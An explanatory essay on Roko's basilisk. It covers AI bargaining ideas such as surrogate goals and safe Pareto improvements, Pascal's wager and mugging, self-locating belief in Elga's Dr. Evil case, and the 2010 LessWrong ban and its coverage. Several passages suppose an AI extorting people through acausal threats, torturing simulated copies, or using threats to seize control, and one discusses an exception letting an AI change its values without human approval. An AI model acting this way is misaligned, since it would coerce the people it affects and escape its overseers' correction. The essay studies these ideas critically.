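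A surrogate goal works only if the threatener knows about it and believes that the target will respond to threats against it. If the designers made the target refuse those threats more often because carrying them out is harmless, the threatener would go back to threatening the real harm. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. In an acausal threat, the threatener would have to predict the surrogate goal without being told about it. A threatener who wanted to cause the real harm for its own sake might have no reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead.

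### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if nobody ends up worse off whatever strategies the parties started with. DiGiovanni and colleagues defined it as a transformation *f* of the players' programs such that

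*U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*)

for every player and every combination of programs *p*, with a strict gain for at least one player in at least one case. For instance, two sides that would otherwise fight over territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. They avoid the destruction without having to agree on who deserves the land.

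Programs can do something similar by renegotiating. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the original result. In the scheduling example, the original programs insist on different slots, but renegotiation programs could agree to move any failed meeting to slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

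The players still need a reason to use such programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players who maximise expected utility never expect to do worse by replacing an ordinary program with a suitable renegotiation program. The result assumes that each player is certain the other will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. To make the change, players must also prefer renegotiation when both programs give them the same expected payoff.

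Two players might still insist on different improvements, which would reproduce the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solved this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on what the other program offers. Under similar assumptions, they proved that players are willing to renegotiate until each gets at least the worst payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each person a payoff of 1. They also proved that in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, there are beliefs under which the players get no more than this minimum.

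In the threat game, efficient outcomes range from extortion to no threat, so the worst efficient payoff is 0 for the sender and −3 for the target. If both sides have made incompatible commitments, renegotiation could save the target from losing 10, but it guarantees the target only −3, which is no better than giving in to the threat. Safe Pareto improvements can therefore protect an agent from the consequences of a fight, but not from extortion.

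They might also encourage larger demands. If two AIs know that they can avoid the worst consequences of a clash, each has less reason to be moderate. Others may therefore take part only if this will not raise demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to state this condition precisely. One version requires that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter version might also require that the demands not depend on what the agent expected the other side to do.

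According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but people or AIs could accidentally make them impossible. For example, developers might prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal because nobody would be left to approve it. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with people. It says this would add very little risk, although a badly designed exception could give an AI an excuse to change its values for other reasons.

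### What has been proved

Tennenholtz's theorem and the results on renegotiation concern idealised games, in which programs can read one another exactly and always finish running. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assumed that everybody takes part, and left relaxing these assumptions to future work. The target of an acausal threat has no code to inspect and can only guess what the threatener's program would do, so these theorems don't show how such a threat would turn out.

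The claim that advanced AIs will refuse threats without getting into disastrous fights is a conjecture. Yudkowsky believes sufficiently intelligent agents will manage this, but acknowledged that he could not derive a solution from first principles and was only describing properties it should have. Dai, who had thought about the problem since 2009 without much progress, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and thought the answer might simply be for everyone to compete as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some cooperation. Soto thought superintelligent AIs were unlikely to coordinate easily without commitment races. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but does not think the usual arguments show that they will.

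Kokotajlo and Dai also disagreed about how bad exploitation would be if some AIs were better at bargaining than others. Kokotajlo compared it to human societies ruled by an elite, which he said are typically not catastrophic. Dai replied that human exploiters are limited because they need their victims alive, working and not too rebellious. A superintelligent exploiter could avoid these limits by using an acausal threat to make its victims build an AI that shares its goals and then hand over control.

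## Small probabilities, conflicting threats and simulated copies

Someone who doubts that any AI would carry out Roko's threat may still feel unable to dismiss it. They might think the punishment would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should determine how they act. Many people encounter the argument in this form, as a wager. The wager requires much less than the original argument, since Roko's premises only have to be possible.

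### The condition for complying

Let *r* be the probability that an AI punishes a person who refuses to help it, and *h* the probability that the person is punished despite helping. If the punishment would do harm *L* and helping costs *C*, then helping is worthwhile only if

(*r* − *h*) × *L* > *C*.

As in the threat game, only the difference between *r* and *h* matters. An AI that hurt everybody would raise both probabilities by the same amount, so it would give nobody a reason to help.

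Suppose helping causes a person one unit of harm and the punishment would cause a million. Helping is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than one in a million. A person who puts that chance at three in a million if they refuse (*r*) and one in a million if they help (*h*) should help, because they would avoid two units of expected harm by accepting one.

Suppose there is a second possible AI, which competes with the first and would punish anyone who helped its rival. This raises *h* but doesn't change *r*.

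| Chance that the rival punishes helpers (per million) | *r* (per million) | *h* (per million) | Expected harm avoided by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 units |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 units |
| 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 units |

In the middle row, helping avoids less harm than the sacrifice it requires. In the last row, helping makes punishment more likely. If the punishment were ten times worse, helping would again be the better choice in the middle row, because the person would avoid five units of harm, but there would be a stronger reason to refuse in the last row. So if the harm can be arbitrarily large, the sacrifice hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether *r* is greater than *h*.

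### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal made the best-known argument of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the argument is that believing in God brings an infinite reward if God exists, while every other outcome has a finite value. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so people should believe in God however unlikely they think it is that God exists.

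The usual reply is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way", and later philosophers proposed more candidate gods. James Cargile imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* attribute to Martin another candidate, a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The rival AI in the table corresponds to another religion's god, and an AI that punished its own helpers would be a perverse master.

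Infinite rewards make the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager almost too easy to raise. If there is any chance of a god who saves only sceptics, disbelief has infinite expected value too. So does tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Duncan, 2018) takes such results as a sign that infinity is the wrong way to represent the prize. Suppose an urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and another wins if you draw the white one. With an infinite prize, both tickets have infinite expected value, but anyone would choose the black-marble ticket.

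Duncan therefore replaced infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number. Christian belief is then better than disbelief only if a god who favours Christians is more probable than a god who favours sceptics, that is, if *r* exceeds *h*. Duncan thought scripture gives very weak evidence for the first god. But a god who provided too little evidence would be less unjust in rewarding people who respected the lack of it than in rewarding people who ignored it, which makes the second god slightly more plausible. Both gods are extremely improbable, so their probabilities differ by only a minute fraction of a per cent, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. Duncan concluded that the wager does not show whether belief or disbelief is better.

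### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The number with four arrows is far larger still, yet it takes only a few symbols to write down. This is a problem for anyone who uses a formal version of Occam's razor to judge hypotheses by their simplicity, because a slightly longer description can make the stakes vastly greater while making the hypothesis only a little less probable.

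Yudkowsky accepted the many-gods reply to Pascal because infinite values are all the same size and can cancel out. Enormous finite values cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. An AI that strictly maximised expected utility would act on whatever tiny differences remained. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he had no satisfactory solution.

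*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into an offer. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that a mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for the money, so Pascal hands over his wallet. If Pascal made a mistake, it was naming a probability before he knew the size of the promise.

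Roko's basilisk resembles Pascal's mugging, except that there is no mugger, and the victims work out both the threat and its size for themselves. In a dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), a character notices that this is possible, since anyone can imagine that the next person they talk to is secretly making them the mugger's offer.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging has limits, because many people expect superintelligent AI to exist, while few expect visitors from another dimension. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. Someone who believes that refusing raises their chance of torture by 1 per cent faces, by everyday standards, a large risk. The remedies for Pascal's mugging will not help them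 much, and they should ask instead whether the estimate is any good.

### What the remedies cost

It is hard to find a rule for refusing the mugger that has no strange consequences elsewhere. Most people would rather suffer a year of torment for certain than face a 99 per cent chance of a thousand years. They would probably prefer that gamble to a 98 per cent chance of a million years, and so on. If each step multiplies the duration by a thousand and lowers the probability by a hundredth of its value, the probability after 2,000 steps is about one in 540 million. If every gamble is worse than the one before, this remote chance of a vastly longer torment is worse than a certain year of it.

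*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that no theory can avoid trouble of this sort. Some theories are reckless, which means they recommend giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. Others are timid, which means they allow people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

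Bounded utility, a timid remedy, sets a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing can be more than a million times as bad as the burden of helping, a difference of less than one in a million between *r* and *h* never justifies helping. But outcomes near the limit become almost equally bad, so someone might prefer a 50 per cent chance of a million years of torment to a 51 per cent chance of a thousand years. The limit also has to be low enough to make a difference. A limit of a million would not change the first row of the table.

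Another remedy is to make the probability of a threat fall as the claimed harm grows. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

This keeps the expected gain below a millionth of a day, whatever the mugger promises. The mugger then announces that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected gain becomes unlimited again. Pascal can switch to a formula that falls faster, but he admits that he would choose it only because it lets him keep his wallet.

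The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason, which is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a claim that you are in that position deserves a correspondingly low probability. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. Hanson's argument also gives little reason to dismiss a threat to torture only you. A longer punishment is not always much less likely than a shorter one, since a computer that could simulate a person's torment for a thousand years might be able to do so for a million.

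People could instead ignore any probability below some threshold. Cibinel (2023) argued that every precise way of doing this either brings back verdicts like the ones it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, objected that ignoring small probabilities would also rule out long shots worth taking. Suppose a warlord asks for your pocket change and offers in return to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Snow is extremely unlikely, but most people would pay.

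Kaczmarek proposed letting people ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that can come true only if some theory they hardly believe is correct. Interdimensional magic is outlandish in this sense, but snow in Los Angeles is not. An AI that punishes people for not helping to create it is harder to classify, because many people believe that superintelligent machines are coming, but far fewer accept the decision theory that would give such a machine a reason to punish anyone for past behavior.

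Hiller and Hasan defended a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection. They argued that you may disregard a tiny chance of a great reward if choosing otherwise might bring you one of many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. This reply leaves ordinary expected utility theory intact, but it works only if the unmentioned possibilities balance the one you were told about.

### Do the possible AIs cancel out?

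Threats from opposing imaginary AIs don't always cancel out. If Roko's reasoning is right, an AI that punishes people for refusing to help it becomes more likely to exist. A perverse master, which punishes its own helpers, would become less likely to exist, so it has no similar motive and is a poor counterweight. A rival AI is a better counterweight because it gains when people refuse to help its competitor. So is an AI that punishes people who give in to extortion, in order to discourage it.

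Defenders of the wager can answer that hardly anyone has heard of these other AIs. Some defenders of Pascal similarly dismissed invented gods because no tradition supports them. A god's popularity is weak evidence that it exists, but popularity matters more for an acausal threat, which works only on people who predict it. But this reply fails for people who have already thought of a rival AI, since they can predict its threat as easily as the original one.

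Defenders can also appeal to simplicity, as William Lycan and George Schlesinger did for a perfect God. A single AI that punishes everyone who refuses is a simpler idea than several AIs with conflicting demands. But a person who wants to comply has to choose a particular action, and it is unclear which one would help. Money given to one AI company might delay another company's system. Safety research might bring a given AI closer, or lead its builders to design it differently. The less a person knows about which actions would help, the smaller the difference between *r* and *h*.

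If people can't tell a sincere threat from a bluff, neither the original AI nor its rival gains by punishing anyone, and their threats add very little to *r* or *h*.

None of this shows that the remaining probabilities are exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Duncan's weaker conclusion, that nobody knows which is greater, seems more reasonable. Suppose someone's best estimates of *r* − *h* range from minus two to plus three in a million. Increasing the harm then makes helping look better at one end of the range and worse at the other. The wager was supposed to show that people must help however small the probability, but it cannot do so without establishing that the difference is positive. A person who uses the midpoint, 0.5 in a million, would still give in to a large enough threat, but they would be relying on a number for which they have almost no evidence.

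### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In the cases so far, the person making the choice has known who they are, but a threat against copies can leave them unsure whether they are the original or a copy. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

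The Force can contact Dr. Evil, so this is not an acausal threat. But it cannot harm him directly, and he might reply that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga thought this missed the point because Dr. Evil cannot tell from his memories whether he is the duplicate. He knows that two people are now in the state he is in, that both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, and that one of them is wrong about who he is. If he is the duplicate and refuses, he will be tortured, so he ought to surrender.

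Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Elga defended a principle for them called Indifference. It requires people to consider two predicaments equally likely if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Dr. Evil should therefore put the chance that he is the duplicate at one half. Without the restriction to a single world, people would have to consider themselves as likely to be brains in vats as to be living ordinary lives, which Elga called absurd.

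Elga supported the principle with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, only Al wakes up. If it lands tails, only the duplicate does. Elga argued that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still put heads at 10 per cent. Let *a* be the probability that Al would give to being Al if both had woken. Then

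0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* is one half.

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), Azhar, Guth and Namjoo objected that Elga's argument is circular. If Al began 90 per cent sure that he would be Al, waking up would raise his probability for heads from 10 to 50 per cent. Waking would leave that probability unchanged only if he already considered the two identities equally likely, which is what Elga set out to prove. The three still found Indifference reasonable, and agreed that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

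Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), rejected the principle itself. His main objection was that it confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good grounds for giving every number the same probability. Whether a city will suffer a nuclear attack this century is uncertain, because nobody has good grounds for giving it a precise probability. Weatherson thought Al's question about his identity was also uncertain, and that it would make the coin uncertain too. He compared Al to Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a die to decide which horse to back. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the number on the die matches the winning horse. Since she knows nothing about the horses, she can no longer give each result of the roll a precise probability.

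On this view, Dr. Evil's probability of being the duplicate might be a range, such as 20 to 80 per cent. He would still have reason to surrender if even a 20 per cent risk of torture were too much for him. If the range went down to zero, the argument would not settle what he should do. Weatherson also pointed out that Indifference fails with infinitely many numbered duplicates, because it gives each number a probability of zero although every duplicate certainly has a number.

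Elga accepted the conclusion uneasily, because Dr. Evil could have prepared a defence. Suppose he had filled his base with 100 brains in vats, all having his experiences and all due to be tortured if they surrendered. He could then be any of 102 individuals. Refusing would carry a 1 in 102 chance of torture, and surrendering a 100 in 102 chance. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race". The rival AIs pose the same problem, but with probabilities instead of numbers of copies.

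### Reconstructions of the dead

In some versions of Roko's argument, the AI punishes reconstructions of people who died before it existed. This threat could matter to people who care what happens to their copies. By Elga's reasoning, it could also matter to people who don't, because a person reading about the AI might already be one of the copies. But Dr. Evil could take several things for granted that this person cannot.

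Dr Evil knew that his duplicate existed. A reader can at most assign some probability to an AI making copies, and Elga's Indifference principle does not increase it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that an AI will make a million copies of you exactly as you are now. Indifference divides that one in a thousand equally among you and the copies, so your chance of being a copy is just under one in a thousand. Some philosophers would also give extra weight to worlds that contain more observers, which would raise the figure to about 99.9 per cent, but Indifference doesn't require this extra weight.

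The copies must also feel exactly as the reader does, down to the same apparent memories. The approximate copies that some LessWrong users had in mind would not meet this condition. A copy that woke up in a torture chamber would also fail, because somebody reading at home can tell that they are not in one. The AI would have to let each copy live through the decision before punishing it.

The AI would also need a reason to simulate and threaten copies of people. The Philosophy Defense Force wanted the real Dr. Evil to surrender, and he had not yet decided. By the time an AI can reconstruct the dead, the originals have made their choices, and a copy that agrees to help inside a simulation contributes nothing to the AI's creation. The thought experiment also stipulates that the Force is honest, whereas nobody can vouch for the AI. The threat therefore still depends on a decision theory that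 makes it worthwhile to punish people after the event, and on people being able to tell whether the threat is sincere.

Whether you might be a copy is a separate question from personal identity, which concerns what makes someone the same person over time and so whether a copy would be you. One view is that you survive wherever your memories and character continue, so an accurate reconstruction would be you. Another is that you survive only if your body or brain does, so the reconstruction would be a new person with misleading memories. Elga made a similar distinction using a memory transplant. If you remember holding a one-eyed teddy bear but know that the memory came from someone else, you can trust that somebody held the bear without believing that you did.

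Doubt about which person you are changes the wager's probabilities, *r* and *h*, while your view of personal identity changes *L*, the harm that the punishment would do to you. Suppose you are certain that you are the original and will die before the AI exists. The threat can then make you fear for yourself only if you think the reconstruction would be you. If you think it would be a stranger, you may still have a moral reason to prevent its suffering, as you would for anyone else. Dr. Evil, by contrast, can be sure that he and the duplicate are different people, and care nothing for the duplicate, but still fear torture because he does not know which of them he is.

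## How the argument became known after the 2010 ban

Few people read Roko's post on LessWrong, because Yudkowsky removed it within hours. Almost everyone else who knows of the basilisk learned about it from copies and retellings, many of which changed both the argument and the account of how LessWrong's users reacted to it.

### The deletion and the ban

Roko had mentioned that one person at SIAI was worried enough about the punishment to have "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted this in an angry reply, which the Alignment Forum account reproduces. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he wrote. He told Roko in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He thought it obvious that people should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, though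 nobody had proved this within TDT.

Yudkowsky said he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against people who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do so knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure he knew them himself. Even an unsound argument can cause nightmares, but it can give a future AI a motive only if some version of it works.

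According to RationalWiki, the post and its discussion were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice saying the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case", and he banned further discussion of the topic. Roko deleted the rest of his posts and comments and left the site.

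In December 2010 another user protested with an ordinary threat, saying they would email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post. The user hoped to get some harmful regulation passed, which would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, and moderators went on deleting discussions of the basilisk, sometimes leaving pages full of "comment deleted" notices. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where people could discuss the subject freely, but the ban on LessWrong continued until 2015.

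### Why Yudkowsky thought the post was hazardous

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information, though Yudkowsky applied the term to ideas whether or not they were plausible. Examples include instructions for building a dangerous technology and a description that triggers someone's anxiety disorder. David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT" (1988) features an extreme case, an image called a basilisk that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. A commenter under Roko's post noticed the argument's resemblance to the basilisk, which later gave the argument its name.

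Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in 2014 in Reddit comments quoted in the Alignment Forum account. He had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people for thinking it, immediately published it. He compared this to the villains in Langford's story spray-painting the basilisk on walls. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. But he saw the post as one of a large class of similar ideas, and he was "afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard. Since he saw no benefit in reading about any of them, he thought even a small chance of harm was enough reason to delete the post.

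Yudkowsky gave this explanation four years later, when the affair had become an embarrassment, so it deserves some caution. His original comment partly supports it, because in it he already doubted that anyone knew enough to make the blackmail work. But he also wrote that the post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do extremely evil things. Readers in 2010 could not have known that he considered Roko's own scenario obviously wrong, and he later admitted he should have made this clear.

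His rule for handling such ideas is to weigh the possible harm from reading them against the possible benefit. It leaves out the effects of trying to suppress them, which were considerable in this case.

### Why the ban drew attention

People often become more interested in information when they learn that somebody is trying to hide it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Roko's post was long, full of jargon and hard for outsiders to follow, and a forbidden idea that had supposedly harmed its readers made a much better story than the post itself.

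RationalWiki notes that the discussions deleted under the ban were generally full of counterarguments, so people worried about the basilisk had fewer places to find reassurance. Some emailed RationalWiki's editors for help, which the editors say is why they wrote their article on the basilisk. The ban also kept LessWrong's users from explaining on the site what they thought of Roko's reasoning.

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger argued that if somebody might plausibly repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, Bensinger thought prolonging the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. The Alignment Forum account quotes a paper on information hazards by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who advised that often "the best response is no response".

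The argument's spread after the ban does not show that suppression usually fails. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, so the famous failures might be rare exceptions. The same commenter said that a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, deleted a post that people had already read and announced the deletion in a dramatic notice.

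### From RationalWiki to Slate and xkcd

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. As the paragraph grew into a separate article, other editors struggled to follow Roko's reasoning and mistook his criticism of Yudkowsky's AI project for an argument in favor of it. Because LessWrong had banned discussion of the subject, RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years.

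RationalWiki's version gradually reached a wider audience. In June 2014, a post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, quoted RationalWiki's statement that some people had suffered "serious psychological distress" over basilisk-like ideas. A month later, Slate published Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

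Auerbach understood better than many later writers that Yudkowsky had censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. But Auerbach also wrote that at least some of LessWrong's members accepted all the assumptions that made it a threat, and repeated a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". The Alignment Forum account objects that the writers who made such claims about LessWrong's members cited no evidence except the site's moderation.

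In November 2014 the popular webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, in which an AI confined to a secure computer tries to persuade people to release it. The strip's hover text, reproduced in explain xkcd's *1450*, makes fun of people who supposedly believed in the basilisk. Its speaker is working on an AI that will torment everyone who fails to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people".

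Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long comment accusing RationalWiki of misrepresenting him. One of his complaints was that its article said TDT treats punishing a copy of you as punishing you, although TDT takes no position on that. The forum's moderators deleted the comment as inflammatory and later restored an edited version. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the strip, several members thought he was making things worse. One observed that nobody had mentioned RationalWiki until he did, and another suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for the institute.

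A member searched Google for LessWrong and the basilisk and found RationalWiki's article as the first result. Nothing on the first page came from Yudkowsky or gave his side. The member proposed writing a plain, factual article for LessWrong's own wiki. Yudkowsky left the thread up but said the official policy was still to "go talk about it somewhere else".

### Bensinger's corrections

LessWrong published such an article in October 2015. Bensinger announced it in a post that said the ban, which had lasted more than five years, was no longer in effect. He also corrected two claims that had become part of the story.

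One misconception was that LessWrong's users accepted Roko's argument. Commenters had promptly rejected it, and its appearance on the site did not mean that anybody else agreed with it, because anyone with a few points from other users could post there. The ban was better evidence of one moderator's fears than of the members' beliefs, which is what people outside the site had taken it to show.

The other claim was that Roko had used the threat of torture to solicit donations for building the AI, when he had been arguing against building it. Bensinger said the mistake came from confusing a description of what would happen if people built the AI with a recommendation to build it. The website Outer Places wrote that Roko wanted everyone to work to "appease" the AI, and Business Insider concluded that "You better help the robots make the world a better place".

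RationalWiki had described the basilisk as "an argument used" to persuade people to adopt certain ideas about AI or even donate money. Bensinger pointed out that nobody had cited an example of anyone using it that way. He called this "citogenesis", the process by which an unsupported claim gains authority as publications repeat it. The difference mattered because using an argument to extort money is much more serious than running a website where somebody once posted a bad argument.

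People understandably thought at first that Roko supported building the AI. He addressed his post to donors and suggested ways for them to avoid punishment. His clearest statement that he opposed building it was in the comments, which Yudkowsky had deleted.

Even LessWrong users could get the details wrong. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022), a member told a newcomer that the story appeared in almost every article about LessWrong because RationalWiki ranked high in search results. The member also called Roko's post a comment and said that the AI would torture everyone who had not contributed to its creation, whereas Roko had worried about people who already knew about existential risk.

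### What outsiders could reasonably conclude

Critics had good reason to suspect that the basilisk had frightened Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and most prominent writer. He had responded to the post in capital letters, said that only clever people could come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and said that the post had harmed readers. RationalWiki acknowledges that neither he nor LessWrong endorses the argument, but says they advocate almost all of its premises.

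Yudkowsky's later statements did not fully remove that suspicion. A member in the *Todays xkcd* thread noted that he had denied that the exact scenario was dangerous, but had not denied that a similar one could be. Another thought he had no right to complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had prevented them from learning about it on LessWrong. Earlier that year he had also removed people from LessWrong's Facebook group, including some who had discussed the Slate article there. He said the removals were part of a general effort to get rid of stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target.

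It was fair to conclude from the deletion that Yudkowsky feared some version of the argument might work, and he has said so himself. But the deletion did not show that LessWrong's users shared his fear, accepted Roko's argument or changed their behaviour because of it. If anything, members' complaints about the ban suggest that many of them thought the danger was exaggerated.

### Musk, Grimes and the basilisk as a religious story

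The basilisk reached its largest audience through the relationship between Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the musician Grimes. In 2018 Musk thought of a pun on "Roko" and "Rococo", the ornate eighteenth-century style, then searched online and found that Grimes had already used it. The Conversation reported that her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" included a character called Rococo Basilisk, modelled partly on Marie Antoinette. Musk wrote to Grimes on Twitter, and they made their relationship public by attending the Met Gala together that May.

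The article also introduced a new version of the dilemma, in which helping to create the AI guarantees that humanity becomes obsolete, while refusing risks eternal punishment. Roko's AI was supposed to serve human values, so helping it would not have had this disadvantage. A few weeks earlier, according to RationalWiki, a character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* had agreed to work on an AI because "our digital overlords" would punish those who had not helped them. Musk's pun shows that he knew of the basilisk, but it is not evidence that he believed the argument or acted on it.

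Also in 2018, the anthropologist Beth Singler published a study of the affair, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, in the journal *Implicit Religion*. Implicit religion means commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a recognised religion. Singler examined the argument's debt to older religious reasoning, the reactions to it, and the expectation that the Singularity will be a being with intentions of its own. The Singularity usually means a point at which AI rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people. Singler was interested that these religious themes appeared in a community that hoped to perfect human rationality and openly derided religion.

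Singler announced an earlier version of the study in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), whose abstract opened with Yudkowsky's deletion notice. The published study cites Yudkowsky, the original post, the Slate article, RationalWiki, Reddit threads and earlier writing on religion and AI, but no survey of LessWrong's users. Public writing of this kind is good evidence of the language people used about the basilisk, but much weaker evidence of how many believed in it, because people who found the idea silly had less reason to write about it at length.

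RationalWiki compares the argument to religion, and recommends reading "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". Bensinger thought people had misunderstood Roko partly because they were tempted to turn unfamiliar ideas into familiar religious ones. Both could be right, since an argument can resemble Pascal's wager even if the person who made it wasn't asking anyone to worship or obey.

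### The basilisk in 2026

Popular writers still use the ban to make the argument sound dangerous. IFLScience, a popular science site, presents the basilisk as a thought experiment "you might regret reading about" and wrongly says that LessWrong only "briefly banned" it. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, reprints a passage in which the commentator Carl Brown quotes a description of the AI's threat and then calls the basilisk an "unhinged" belief.

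Others have made the basilisk a symbol of the AI industry. Albert Burneko wrote *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, September 2026) in response to two Anthropic engineers who had said on Twitter that AI might kill everyone. He presented the basilisk as an argument that people should work to bring the AI into existence, and compared it to the attitude of AI developers who warn of disaster but treat the technology as inevitable. Burneko offered no evidence that either engineer believed Roko's argument, but his comparison does not depend on that. He called the basilisk an "enticement to abandon the concept of human intention altogether", because it encourages people to submit to an imagined future instead of choosing a different one. Roko himself had wanted his readers to change that future by changing the AI's goal before anyone built it.

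## How many people believed it, feared it or gave money

When journalists write that people "believe in" the basilisk, they may mean that those people know the argument, accept it, fear it or have acted because of it. Only the last is influence on a decision, and it is the hardest to establish.

### Knowing, believing, fearing and acting

Knowing the argument means being able to say roughly what it claims. A joke is enough to show this, so Musk's pun is good evidence that he had come across the basilisk. Believing it means thinking that a future AI would have a reason to punish people who did not help. The best evidence of belief is a statement from the person, preferably detailed enough to show which version they accept.

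Fearing the argument means feeling worry or distress about it, and evidence of fear should include how long the feeling lasted and how bad it was. Acting on the argument means deciding something differently because of it. Donating to an AI charity or working in AI does not show this by itself, because people have many other reasons to do both. The evidence would be stronger if someone changed course soon after reading the argument and gave it as the reason at the time, or if they behaved differently from similar people who had never heard of it.

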